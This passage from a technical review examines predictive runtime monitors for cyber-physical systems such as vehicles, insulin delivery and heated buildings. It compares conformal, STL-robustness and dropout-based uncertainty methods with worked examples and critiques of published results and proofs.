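Bortolussi and colleagues expected the Bayesian version to do better than the conformal one with noise or incomplete measurements, and noted that its variance tends to be high in regions without data. Their comparison did not test these conditions, since the networks received the exact state, the labels followed from a known model, and the test states came from the same distribution as the training states.

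The argument about regions without data is reasonable, because epistemic uncertainty should be high there. The argument about noise is less obvious, since an ordinary network trained on noisy measurements can also learn to return 0.7 when 70% of similar cases are unsafe.

The follow-up by Cairoli and colleagues introduced noise and incomplete measurements but tested only conformal monitors, so its results neither confirm nor refute the expectation. Their 2023 tutorial concentrates on conformal prediction because of its coverage guarantee, but that guarantee does not show which method would detect more errors under noise. The follow-up compared two designs on six systems. The first uses one network to predict the label directly from a short history of measurements, while the second uses one network to estimate the history of true states and another to predict the label from it. For the pendulum,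 where the monitor receives only a noisy measure of energy, estimating the states first raised accuracy from 96.27% to 98.42% and lowered the rejection rate from 27.32% to 10.01%. Error detection was similar, at 93.48% for direct prediction and 91.14% with state estimation.

The follow-up also used states taken in sequence from long runs, which violate exchangeability. Coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.9% at a target of 95%, and Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds in practice. The test was favourable, since the calibration and test runs came from the same simulator with starting states drawn in the same way. On the spiking neuron, the design that estimates the state first had 95.0% coverage, but the network was only 90.4% accurate. The rejection rule rejected 26.6% of predictions and still accepted 18% of the errors, or about 170 wrong predictions in every 10,000 predictions.

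In a final experiment, Cairoli and colleagues increased the measurement noise during operation. On the water tanks, accuracy and the detection rate fell while the rejection rate rose. They propose watching the rejection rate as a sign that conditions have changed. This could be useful because an operator can measure it without knowing the correct labels. But the falling detection rate means that the monitor accepted a larger share of its errors as it made more of them.

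## Conformal intervals for the margin by which a requirement will be met

The monitors compared above return only a label. If a monitor instead predicts robustness, the margin by which a requirement will be met, the controller can adjust its response to the size of that margin. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) suggest intervening little or not at all when the predicted value is high and correcting more strongly when it is low.

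### Robustness of a short run

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) builds requirements from inequalities about a system's state and a few operators. For "stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle for the next 10 seconds", the inequality is $d \ge 2$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle. The operator is "always", written $G$ for "globally":

$$G_{[0,10]}(d \ge 2).$$

Here is a run with a measurement every 2 seconds:

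| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Margin (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The smallest margin gives this run a robustness of +0.4.

Suppose the vehicle must also come within 1 metre of a goal at some point in the same 10 seconds. The robustness of an "eventually" requirement is the largest margin over that period, because one success is enough. A closest approach of 0.8 metres therefore gives a robustness of +0.2. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller value, so the whole run has a robustness of +0.2. "Or" takes the larger value, and "not" reverses the sign.

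The calculated margin depends partly on the designer's choices. If measurements are taken 2 seconds apart, the vehicle could come within 1.9 metres of the obstacle between measurements without changing the calculated margin. When a requirement combines quantities in different units, such as a liquid's level and its temperature, the choice of units affects which margin is smaller.

### Two quantiles and a correction

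For a system that behaves randomly, the monitor has to predict a distribution of robustness values. Simulating hundreds of runs from the current state would reveal it, but usually too slowly. Cairoli and colleagues do the simulation in advance:

1. Sample many states, simulate 50 random runs from each, and compute the robustness of every run.
2. Use some of the states to train a network that predicts the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of robustness from the state.
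3. On the remaining states, the calibration set, measure how far each true value $y$ falls outside the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles: $E = \max(\hat q_{\text{low}} - y,\; y - \hat q_{\text{high}})$.
4. Find the correction $\tau$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, and move both ends of every new interval outwards by $\tau$.

In step 2, the training loss for the 5% quantile is 0.95 per unit of error when the true value lies below the prediction and 0.05 per unit when it lies above. This loss is lowest when 5% of the true values lie below the prediction. Steps 3 and 4 are the split conformal procedure with a different score, and the combination is called conformalized quantile regression.

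Suppose the network predicts quantiles of 0.2 and 1.5. A true value of 0.9 lies between them and has a score of −0.6, while a true value of −0.1 lies outside and has a score of 0.3. If the correction is 0.3, the monitor reports the interval [−0.1, 1.8]. This interval contains zero, so the monitor cannot classify the state as safe, even though both predicted quantiles are positive. With a correction of 0.1, the interval would be [0.1, 1.6] and the verdict would be "safe".

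All states get the same correction, but the distance between the quantiles varies, so the intervals are wider where the future is less predictable. The correction can also be negative. If the network's quantiles are too far apart, most scores are below zero and the intervals shrink.

### Coverage, width and speed on simulated systems

Cairoli and colleagues tested the method on an automatic anaesthesia pump, a heated tank whose pumps and valve can jam, buildings with two, four or eight heated rooms, and networks of two, four or six genes that repress one another. The target coverage was 90%. The table shows some of their results. The true range is the interval that holds 90% of the simulated values from a state. Both widths are in scaled units. The last column counts states that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe but whose interval contained zero.

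| Requirement | Coverage before / after correction (%) | Interval width / true range | Clear states left undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, "always" | 87.9 / 88.0 | 0.135 / 0.050 | 14.5 |
| Anaesthesia, "eventually" | 89.9 / 91.3 | 0.450 / 0.194 | 3.5 |
| Two rooms, room 2 | 90.9 / 91.6 | 0.259 / 0.164 | 11.0 |
| Eight rooms, room 1 | 89.0 / 89.9 | 0.235 / 0.222 | 31.1 |
| Two genes, gene 1 | 89.0 / 89.9 | 0.874 / 0.800 | 7.0 |
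| Six genes, gene 5 | 88.3 / 89.8 | 0.317 / 0.203 | 0.0 |

Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the method always met its guarantee, but coverage was 87.98% on the first anaesthesia requirement and slightly below 90% on many others. Chance could explain these shortfalls. Each test state had 500 runs, but runs from the same state share the network's error there, so the precision of the coverage estimate depends mainly on the number of states, which was only a few hundred.

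The anaesthesia intervals are worse than their coverage suggests, because they miss 12% of the values despite being, on average, 2.7 times as wide as the true range. Many must therefore be wrong for their state, either wider than needed or in the wrong place. Across all the tests, the intervals were on average 34% wider than the true range.

The correction changed coverage by less than 2 percentage points everywhere, because the network's quantiles were already nearly accurate. On these systems, it was mostly a safeguard against a badly trained network. But a small correction can matter when many states are close to the limit. In room 1 of the eight-room building, it widened the intervals by under 2% and reduced wrong verdicts from 3.9% to 1.3% of states.

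Prediction takes microseconds on a graphics processor, but generating the data beforehand took from half an hour for two rooms to about 20 hours for the largest systems, and training took another 30 minutes to 6 hours.

Changing the requirement normally means training a new network. To avoid this when two monitored requirements are joined by "and", Cairoli and colleagues propose reporting the union of the two 90% intervals. Their proof that the union also has 90% coverage fails because it shows only that at least one of the two robustness values lies in the union, not that the smaller one does, and the smaller one is the joint robustness. If each interval overestimates the margin on a different 10% of runs, the union can miss the smaller value on 20% of runs. This worst case did not occur in the tests, where the union's coverage was between 89.9% and 94.3%.

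Their other proposal does have a valid guarantee. It takes the smaller of the two lower quantiles and the smaller of the two upper quantiles, then computes a new correction on calibration data for the joint requirement. The resulting intervals were on average 10% wider than the true range, compared with 19% for the union.

### Calibrating the margin or the path

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining by predicting the system's path, which can then be used to check any requirement. The predictor is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. There are two ways to account for errors in the predicted path.

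The direct method computes the robustness of the predicted path and calibrates that number. For each calibration run, the score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a positive score means the prediction was too high. With an error level of 5%, the method finds a value $C$ such that about 95% of the scores are at most $C$. The monitor declares a run safe if the run's predicted robustness is greater than $C$.

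The indirect method calibrates the path itself. At each future time step, it draws a ball around the predicted position and computes robustness for the worst position in each ball. Suppose the predicted distances to an obstacle over three steps are 2.9, 2.6 and 3.1 metres, and the balls have radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 metres. The worst-case margins over the 2-metre limit are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 metres, so the run's robustness is at least 0.2 metres if the true path stays inside the balls. Knowing that the second step has the smallest margin could help a planner choose a better path.

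With this method, every ball must contain the true state at its step, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the error level equally among the steps. A 5% level over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each. A finite radius then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, whereas the direct method needs only 19. Assuming the worst case at every step also makes the bound more conservative.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that must stay above an altitude limit for the next 2 seconds, using 5,680 calibration runs. The direct bound held on 96 of 100 test runs, and the indirect bounds were visibly more cautious. For a simulated car in a long left turn, they used only the direct method and had only 200 calibration runs per controller. One requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre after the first 10 seconds. The other was that, within 5 seconds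 of any deviation above 1.25 metres, the car begin a 5-second stretch closer to the centre. For the four combinations of two controllers and two requirements, the bound held on 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 runs. With so few runs, even 92 of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 95%.

No retraining is needed here, but the direct method subtracts the same $C$ from every prediction, regardless of how predictable the state is. Each calibration also covers only a forecast made at one chosen moment. If a monitor makes ten forecasts during a run, each with a 5% error level, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%.

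### Calibrating before or after combining time steps

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, with a monitor that works from images. The monitor checks whether a requirement has held over the last few time steps and does not forecast. Its uncertainty comes from estimating distances and speeds from small overhead images.

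One version, the rolling monitor, estimates seven current quantities, such as the clearance ahead, and keeps its past estimates. It calibrates the errors at individual steps and then combines the steps. The other version, the semantic-basis monitor, directly predicts combined values, such as the smallest clearance over the last 16 steps, and calibrates those predictions.

Hoxha and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, and on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, redrawn as overhead images. The table shows how much each monitor subtracts from its estimate to get a 90% lower bound on the clearance ahead.

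| Steps looked back | Crossing: before / after combining | Waymo: before / after combining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 1.64 / 0.82 |
| 16 | 2.25 / 0.56 | 2.94 / 1.91 |

Calibrating before combining must allow for the largest error at any step in the window, and a longer window gives more chances for a large error. Calibrating afterwards counts only errors in the smallest clearance, so an overestimate made while the pedestrian was far away does no harm. However, calibrating afterwards makes the learning task harder, with 70 outputs instead of 7, which probably explains why the rolling monitor does better over short windows at the crossing. Over 16 steps there, where the rule was almost never broken, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87.4% of steps as safe and the rolling monitor 60.0%.

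These bounds hold with 90% probability at one randomly chosen moment. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the largest error in each episode so that, with 90% probability, the bounds hold at every moment of an episode. This guarantee covers repeated forecasts, but it reduced the share of steps certified over the 16-step window at the crossing to about 36% for both monitors. According to the paper's text, the rolling monitor does better on both data sets under this stronger guarantee, but the paper's table shows smaller corrections for it on Waymo and larger ones at the crossing.

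The same idea also works for combined requirements. If the monitor calibrates the largest scaled error across all the components, their lower bounds all hold at once with 90% probability. The smallest of these bounds is then a valid lower bound for an "and" of the components, and the largest is a valid lower bound for an "or", because taking the smaller or larger of two numbers never turns an underestimate into an overestimate.

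### How often a "safe" verdict is wrong

An operator who sees "safe" wants to know how often that verdict is wrong, and 90% average coverage does not directly answer this. Suppose half of all states receive an all-positive interval. The intervals may miss the true robustness in 10% of all cases. If every miss falls among the states declared safe, and the true value is negative each time, then 20% of the "safe" verdicts end in violation. With an error level $\alpha$ and a share $s$ of states declared safe, the most that coverage alone guarantees is

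$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{declared safe}) \le \frac{\alpha}{s}.$$

If the monitor declares only a tenth of states safe at a 10% error level, this bound is 100%, which makes it useless. Using the 5% and 95% quantiles doesn't halve the risk, because the misses can all be on the low side without violating the guarantee.

Both forecasting papers state their results in ways that hide this gap. In their 2022 problem statement, Cairoli and colleagues ask for 90% coverage from each individual state, but conformalized quantile regression guarantees it only on average over states. Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem that the requirement holds with at least 95% probability if the predicted robustness exceeds $C$, but their proof bounds the share of all runs that are declared safe and then fail. They note that the guarantee is an average over test and calibration runs.

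Their test counts have the same limitation. For the car, they report that a "safe" verdict implied that the requirement was met in 98 to 100 of 100 runs, but runs that the monitor never declared safe also count as successes. One failure in 100 runs would be a 2% error rate if the monitor had declared 50 of them safe, and 10% if it had declared only 10.

The Waymo results of Hoxha and colleagues show how large the gap can be in practice. On one rule, which held on 62% of steps, the semantic-basis monitor certified 32.6% of steps and was wrong on 8.6% of those, well below the 31% that the formula allows. A simpler baseline, which divides the error level among the individual predictions, has the same kind of 90% guarantee, but it certified only 0.1% of steps on the same rule and was wrong on about a quarter of them. That error rate is imprecise because it is based on a few dozen steps at most.

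A monitor can also miss many unsafe steps even when few of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. On another Waymo rule, which held on 96% of steps, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of steps as safe, and 98.5% of those verdicts were right. Yet it certified 31.9% of the unsafe steps as safe. A monitor that called every step safe would be wrong on only 4% of steps, which is less than a 10% error level permits.

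A stricter guarantee reduces these errors but makes the monitor less useful. With whole-episode calibration, neither version certified an unsafe step on Waymo, but the semantic-basis monitor's certified share fell from 32.6% to 4.3% on the first rule and from 85.0% to 52.0% on the second.

### Separate intervals for separate futures

Another solution is to calibrate within groups. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with several distinct possible futures, called modes. For example, a car at a junction may turn left, go straight or illegally turn right into a one-way street. A single interval for the car's robustness has to run from the value for the illegal turn to the value for the safest path, including values in between that no path produces. The interval contains zero, and the planner can't tell from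 it which choice is dangerous.

GenQPM generates many possible paths from the current state using a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples. A classifier sorts the paths by mode. For each mode, the monitor takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of robustness and corrects them using only calibration runs from that mode. A new requirement needs new calibration scores but no retraining. Unlike a single predicted path, the generated paths show how much the outcome varies.

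The table compares a single interval for all futures with mode-wise intervals, assuming the correct mode of each path is known. The mode-wise width is the total length the intervals cover together. The target coverage is 90% in every mode.

| Test | Width, single interval | Width, mode-wise | Lowest coverage in any mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9 |
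| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3 |
| Junction, keep clear of a car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6 |
| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2 |

The intervals narrow by roughly half when the modes lead to clearly different margins. They widen by 18% for the rule about keeping clear of another car, which every mode satisfied, probably because there was no gap between the modes to cut out and each mode still needed its own correction. The table from Cairoli and colleagues has coverage values as low as 86.2%, although they conclude that coverage always reached the target in every mode.

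The infinite width comes from the room with obstacles, where the vehicle rarely takes two of the four routes. When a trained classifier assigned the modes, coverage on those two routes was 100%, which infinite intervals achieve trivially.

Rare groups take many runs to calibrate. If each mode needs around 100 calibration examples, a mode that occurs in 2% of runs requires about 5,000 runs. Grouping by weather or road type would multiply the number of runs needed in the same way, and the rarest conditions may be the ones an operator most wants to know about.

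Mode-wise intervals are most useful when the monitored vehicle can choose its mode. If another driver chooses it, the monitor must consider every mode that might occur, and one unsafe mode can rule out a "safe" verdict. If a planner starts choosing modes by their intervals, the states in which it uses each mode may also differ from those in the calibration runs.

Within a mode, coverage is still an average over states. If half the states in a mode receive an all-positive interval, up to 20% of the resulting "safe" verdicts can again be wrong. A designer can bound this error rate by testing the finished monitor on fresh runs. The designer keeps one verdict per run and counts the violations among those declared safe. By the earlier failure-rate calculation, 300 independent "safe" verdicts without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. If the monitor declares half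 of the runs safe, this takes about 600 runs.

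## Bayesian forecasts tuned to a safety requirement

A Bayesian forecaster produces a band of plausible futures without a calibration set, and a monitor can check a requirement against the whole band. In *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2021) built such a monitor for urban air quality and traffic. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended it to insulin delivery and driving, where much of the uncertainty comes from human behaviour.

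### From repeated forecasts to a verdict

The forecaster is an LSTM, which would normally return the same forecast every time for the same history. The monitor makes it vary with Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Run the network $N$ times on the recent history. Dong and colleagues use 30 runs.
2. At each future step $t$, compute the mean $\theta_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the forecasts, and fit a normal distribution.
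3. Choose a confidence level, such as 95%, and take the central range of each distribution. Together, the ranges form a band over time.

Ma and colleagues then check the band with Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U), an extension of the logic described earlier. A band strongly satisfies a requirement if every path inside it meets the requirement, and weakly satisfies it if at least one path does. They recommend requiring strong satisfaction for safety and weak satisfaction for softer goals such as saving energy.

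The 2021 monitor returns only these verdicts. Dong and colleagues added a lower and an upper bound on requirement robustness, for the worst and best paths in the band. Here is an example adapted from theirs, in which blood glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL:

| Minutes ahead | Forecast band (mg/dL) | Margin over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 to 100 | +15 to +30 |
| 20 | 60 to 80 | −10 to +10 |
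| 30 | 40 to 65 | −30 to −5 |

For an "always" requirement, the monitor takes the smallest lower margin and the smallest upper margin as the bounds on robustness. If only the first row counts, the bounds are +15 and +30, so the band strongly satisfies the requirement. Over 20 minutes, they are −10 and +10, so the band satisfies it only weakly. Over 30 minutes, they are −30 and −5, so even the best path in the band violates the requirement.

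Ma and colleagues can also compute the highest confidence level at which the strong verdict still holds. Suppose the forecasts for one step have a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 10. The limit of 70 is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the central range that just reaches it holds 77% of the distribution, so the verdict is strong at any level below 77%. The forecast probability of staying above 70 is higher, at 88%, because half of the remaining 23% lies above that range.

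### A formula that makes the band too narrow

The 2021 paper defines the band as

$$\theta_t \pm \delta\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\delta$ should be about 1.96 for a 95% band. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ gives a confidence interval for the average of the dropout forecasts. It does not give a range for the next glucose reading. In the example with a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 10, 30 runs give a band from 78.4 to 85.6, and the monitor reports that glucose will stay above 70. Without the division, the band runs from 62.4 to 101.6 and the monitor warns of a possible violation. With enough runs, the band in the formula shrinks to a line.

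The same paper calculates the highest confidence level using $\sigma_t$ without the division, so the two definitions differ by a factor of 5.5 at 30 runs. Dong and colleagues refer to the normal distribution's confidence interval but give no formula for its width. If their code follows the 2021 definition, the "95%" band contains the true value far less than 95% of the time.

### Choosing dropout by its verdicts

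The width of the band also depends on how the designer applies dropout. Ma and colleagues consider four types, which act on either whole units or single connections, and either switch them off or multiply them by a random factor around 1. Each type has a rate $p$, which is the share that stays on, not the share dropped. Designers often choose these settings by habit or by how often the band contains the true path, but the latter favours needlessly wide bands, which seldom satisfy a requirement strongly.

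Ma and colleagues instead choose the type and rate with the lowest loss on held-out data, where the loss depends on the monitor's verdicts:

$$L_{\text{sat}} = 1 - \big(\beta_1 h_s + \beta_2 h_w + (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)\,h_b\big).$$

Here $h_s$ is 1 if the strong verdict agrees with what happened and 0 otherwise, $h_w$ does the same for the weak verdict, and $h_b$ is 1 if the band contains the whole true path. In the experiments, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 0.2, so $h_b$ has 60% of the weight.

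A variant, $L_{\text{cf}}$, replaces the zeros and ones with confidence levels, so the designer does not have to fix a level in advance. One of its terms appears to have the wrong sign. That term uses the smallest confidence level at which the band contains the true path. This level rises as the forecast gets further from the truth, but the loss as printed falls when the level rises.

Dong and colleagues use the robustness bounds:

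$$L_{\text{qt}} = -\beta\,\eta_r + (1-\beta)\,\eta_d.$$

The term $\eta_r$ is the lower robustness bound if the true path satisfied the requirement, and minus the upper bound if it violated the requirement. The other term, $\eta_d$, is the total distance by which the true path lies outside the band, summed over all steps. Suppose a safe path leaves the band by 2 mg/dL at one step, the lower robustness bound is +5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The loss is −2.5 + 1 = −1.5. Widening the band by 2 mg/dL on each side brings the path inside but lowers the bound to +3, so the loss stays at −1.5.

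The tie shows which band width minimises this loss. Widening the band by one unit at every step normally adds $\beta$ to the loss and removes $1-\beta$ for each step at which the truth lies outside the band. With $\beta$ at 0.5, as in the diabetes experiments, the two effects balance when the truth lies outside at an average of one step per forecast. The best band for a 10-step glucose forecast therefore contains 90% of the true values. For a 20-step forecast it would contain 95%, and for a single step it would have zero width. This balance does not depend on the stated confidence level. In practice, the designer can't set the width independently, because changing the dropout also changes the mean forecast.

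### Verdicts on city data and virtual patients

Ma and colleagues tested their losses on air-quality readings from 437 stations in China and traffic counts from 1,490 street segments in New York. Dong and colleagues forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead for 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using 85 days of simulated data for each. Both teams score the verdicts by F1, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. It combines the share of "satisfied" verdicts that are correct with the share of satisfied cases that the monitor identifies.

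| Test data | Chosen by containing the truth | Chosen by likelihood-type loss | $L_{\text{sat}}$ | $L_{\text{cf}}$ | $L_{\text{qt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| Traffic | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.68 | – |
| Adults | 0.66 | – | 0.88 | – | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 0.38 | – | 0.60 | – | 0.71 |
| Children | 0.68 | – | 0.81 | – | 0.90 |

The likelihood-type loss is the more serious rival because it penalises both errors and unnecessary width. The 2021 paper also tests four baselines that fix the dropout type and tune only its rate. None of them beats the better of the two rival scores on either data set.

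The requirement-based losses get the highest F1 scores in every comparison, partly because they select for almost the same thing that F1 measures. The gain is still real, because the scores come from separate test data. But needlessly wide bands may not fully explain the rivals' lower scores. On the traffic data, tuning with $L_{\text{sat}}$ and tuning with the rival loss that counts how often the band contains the true value both led to switching off individual connections. $L_{\text{sat}}$ kept 58% of them and the rival kept 74%, so the $L_{\text{sat}}$ band, which gave better verdicts, was probably wider.

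A useless monitor can also get a high F1 score. Dong and colleagues report violations in 23% of the adolescent data. If that figure refers to the forecast samples, a monitor that always predicted "satisfied" would score about 0.87, well above $L_{\text{qt}}$'s 0.71. In adults, where violations occur in 48% of the data, the same monitor would score only 0.68, compared with 0.93 for $L_{\text{qt}}$.

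### Earlier warnings and better control

Dong and colleagues compared their monitor with one that checks only the mean forecast of the same network. Their monitor warned of the hazard an average of 23.0 minutes ahead in adults (1.2 with the mean forecast), 23.1 in adolescents (9.2) and 18.7 in children (10.6). F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.93 in adults and from 0.88 to 0.90 in children, but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 in adolescents.

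Some of the extra warning time is automatic, because the edge of a band crosses a limit before the mean forecast does. A fixed safety margin around the mean forecast would also give earlier warnings, but Dong and colleagues did not test one. Testing one would have shown whether the dropout spread is useful because it varies from case to case.

The robustness bounds also let a controller scale its response. In the simulated patients, the controller stops the background insulin if the worst forecast path falls below 50 mg/dL, and reduces it by 20% if the path's lowest point is between 50 and 70 mg/dL. It raises the dose in two similar steps when the forecast is too high. Over seven simulated days, the share of time in the healthy range rose from 90.9% to 96.3% in adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% in adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% in children. The number of hazards fell in all three groups, but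 the change was statistically significant only in adults.

The same controller may also give mealtime insulin before the meal, which Dong and colleagues note is known to help. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of the uncertainty bounds. Their driving test has a similar problem. Hazards from harsh braking or acceleration fell from 4.88 to 0.51 per episode for cautious drivers, but the new controller caps the brake and throttle regardless of the monitor's forecast.

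Ma and colleagues ran a simulated New York for 30 days and checked it against 390 requirements. Their monitor detected 189 violations, compared with 267 for an ordinary LSTM, and they attribute the difference to fewer false alarms. Because the monitor helped decide which actions the city took, there may also have been fewer real violations. Waiting times for emergency vehicles fell from 14 to 10 seconds.

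### What "calibrated" means here

Ma and colleagues call their uncertainty "logic-calibrated", and Dong and colleagues describe their loss as calibrating uncertainty. Neither paper reports coverage, the usual test of calibration, which measures how often the true value falls inside the predicted band. Choosing the dropout rate by the verdicts it produces can yield a useful alarm, but a band can give the right verdict without containing the true value. If the true glucose value is 120 and the band runs from 90 to 100, the monitor still correctly reports that glucose will stay above 70.

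Dropout bands may also fail to contain the actual readings when the data are noisy. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats the variance of dropout forecasts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. But Ma and colleagues cite noise as the reason for their monitor. In their air-quality data, stretches with the same hourly averages for five hours diverge widely over the next five. A well-trained network might predict nearly the same average path in every dropout run, even though the actual readings scatter far from it. A designer can widen the band by switching off more of the network, but the extra width will not necessarily appear where the noise is greatest.

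Tests on other forecasting problems suggest that the shortfall can be severe. *Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series* (2024) tested dropout forecasts with a coverage target of 90%. On simulated particle paths, coverage was 79% with little noise and 43% with five times as much, a drop that would be expected if dropout does not account for noise. On daily COVID-19 cases in the UK, coverage was zero. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) also found dropout coverage far from 90%, using 100 runs per forecast. These networks were not tuned with a requirement-based loss, so the figures do not show how often the glucose bands miss.

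### Correcting the width with conformal prediction

A hybrid method can use the dropout spread to measure how hard an input is and conformal prediction to set the final interval width. The result is a normalised interval of the kind described earlier, $\theta(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is the dropout spread and $q$ is the conformal quantile.

In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used this method for a network that estimates pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger, where sensors cannot go. They ran the network 20 times per input and calibrated on 154 simulations. On 310 test simulations, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained 97.8% of pressure values and between 94.2% and 95.4% of values for each of the three velocity components. After correction, coverage for all four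 quantities was within 0.25 percentage points of 95%.

The correction changed little here because the dropout intervals were already nearly right, in sharp contrast to the COVID-19 forecasts. The spread was also informative, with a correlation with the actual error of 0.69 for one velocity component, the highest of the four. Without some correlation, scaling the intervals by the spread would only make them wide in the wrong places.

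*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization and Conformalized Monte Carlo* (2026) adjusts the level of the dropout band instead. It tries a series of levels on the calibration set and keeps the one that gives the desired coverage, so a designer who wants 90% coverage might use the nominal 99% band. This keeps any asymmetry in the forecasts. But the widest possible band runs from the lowest dropout forecast to the highest, so if that band misses too often, no level will reach the target.

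### Conformalised Monte Carlo prediction

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) proposes a method called MC-CP. For numerical predictions, a network estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles. MC-CP averages these estimates over many runs with dropout on to form an interval, then moves both ends outwards by a conformal correction, as in conformalized quantile regression. It also reports the variance of the runs but does not use it to set the interval's width.

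To save time, MC-CP stops the runs once the variance has changed by less than a set threshold for several runs in a row. In a test on house prices, this cut the average number of runs from 1,000 to 503 and the time per prediction from 34 to 17 seconds. Seventeen seconds might be fast enough for a glucose monitor that takes a reading every three minutes, but it is far too slow for a car.

The table shows the percentage of true values inside the intervals, with a target of 90%.

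| Data | Quantile network | With dropout | Conformalized quantile regression | MC-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 23.5 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Abalone | 47.9 | 86.0 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Blog feedback | 70.3 | 86.1 | 90.7 | 95.7 |
| Concrete strength | 20.6 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Protein structure | 49.1 | 81.9 | 94.8 | 96.1 |

Dropout alone misses the target on all five data sets, and both conformal methods meet it. Bethell and colleagues count the higher coverage of MC-CP as an advantage in safety-critical uses. But a designer who wanted 96% coverage could set ordinary conformal prediction to that level, and higher coverage usually requires wider intervals. Bethell and colleagues do not tabulate interval widths for these tests, but they say that MC-CP's intervals are slightly wider on the house-price data.

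The excess probably comes from a mismatch between the calibration and prediction steps of the published algorithm. The calibration step is described as scoring the network's quantiles, with no mention of repeated dropout runs, while the prediction step starts from the dropout averages. The intervals formed by these averages already contain far more of the true values than those formed by the plain network's quantiles, so a correction sized for the plain network would be too large. The usual conformal guarantee requires the same predictor in both steps.

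The calibration sets were also small, at 2% of the test data. The house-price data set has only 506 entries, so at most 10 were available for calibration, and a finite 90% interval needs at least 9. The results on the two smallest data sets, house prices and concrete, are therefore weak evidence for the method.

### What remains of the Bayesian reading

After a conformal correction, the dropout spread still ranks inputs by difficulty, and the intervals are still wider where the sampled networks disagree. But the percentage attached to each interval changes from a probability for one patient's forecast to the average coverage over patients and situations like those in the calibration set.

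The correction also can't add information that the spread lacks. Suppose the dropout forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL both overnight and after meals, but the actual errors have a standard deviation of 5 overnight and 15 after meals. If half the forecasts come from each period, a 90% target leads to intervals of about ±19 mg/dL. These contain nearly every overnight value but only 80% of after-meal values. A network that also predicts the noise, or separate calibration for the two periods, would do better.

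Correcting each step separately would still not guarantee the verdict on a whole path. Dividing the error level among the steps, as in the indirect method, would provide that guarantee, but *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes the resulting intervals as very conservative. Calibrating the lower robustness bound itself, as in the direct method, would probably be better for the glucose monitor. The designer could still choose the dropout settings with $L_{\text{qt}}$, as long as they did not use the calibration runs to do so. The calibration runs would also have to come from patients whose insulin the new controller already adjusts, because its doses change the glucose paths that the monitor has to forecast.

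## Estimating how robust a network is to changed inputs

Designers can also estimate how robust a network is to changed inputs, for example whether its output would change if a camera image became slightly noisier. Some methods examine every small change to a single input. Others estimate the network's accuracy on a stream of inputs that differ from its training data.

### Drawing networks from a posterior

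For an ordinary network, a verification program can search the region around an input for a point at which the output changes by more than a chosen amount. For a Bayesian neural network the answer varies, because every set of weights drawn from the posterior defines a different network. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the share of these networks that fail the check:

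1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and fix them, which gives an ordinary network.
2. Run the verification program on that network, over the whole region around the input.
3. Record a failure if the region contains a point that changes the output too much, and update the share of failures.
4. Stop when a statistical bound guarantees that the estimated share is accurate enough.

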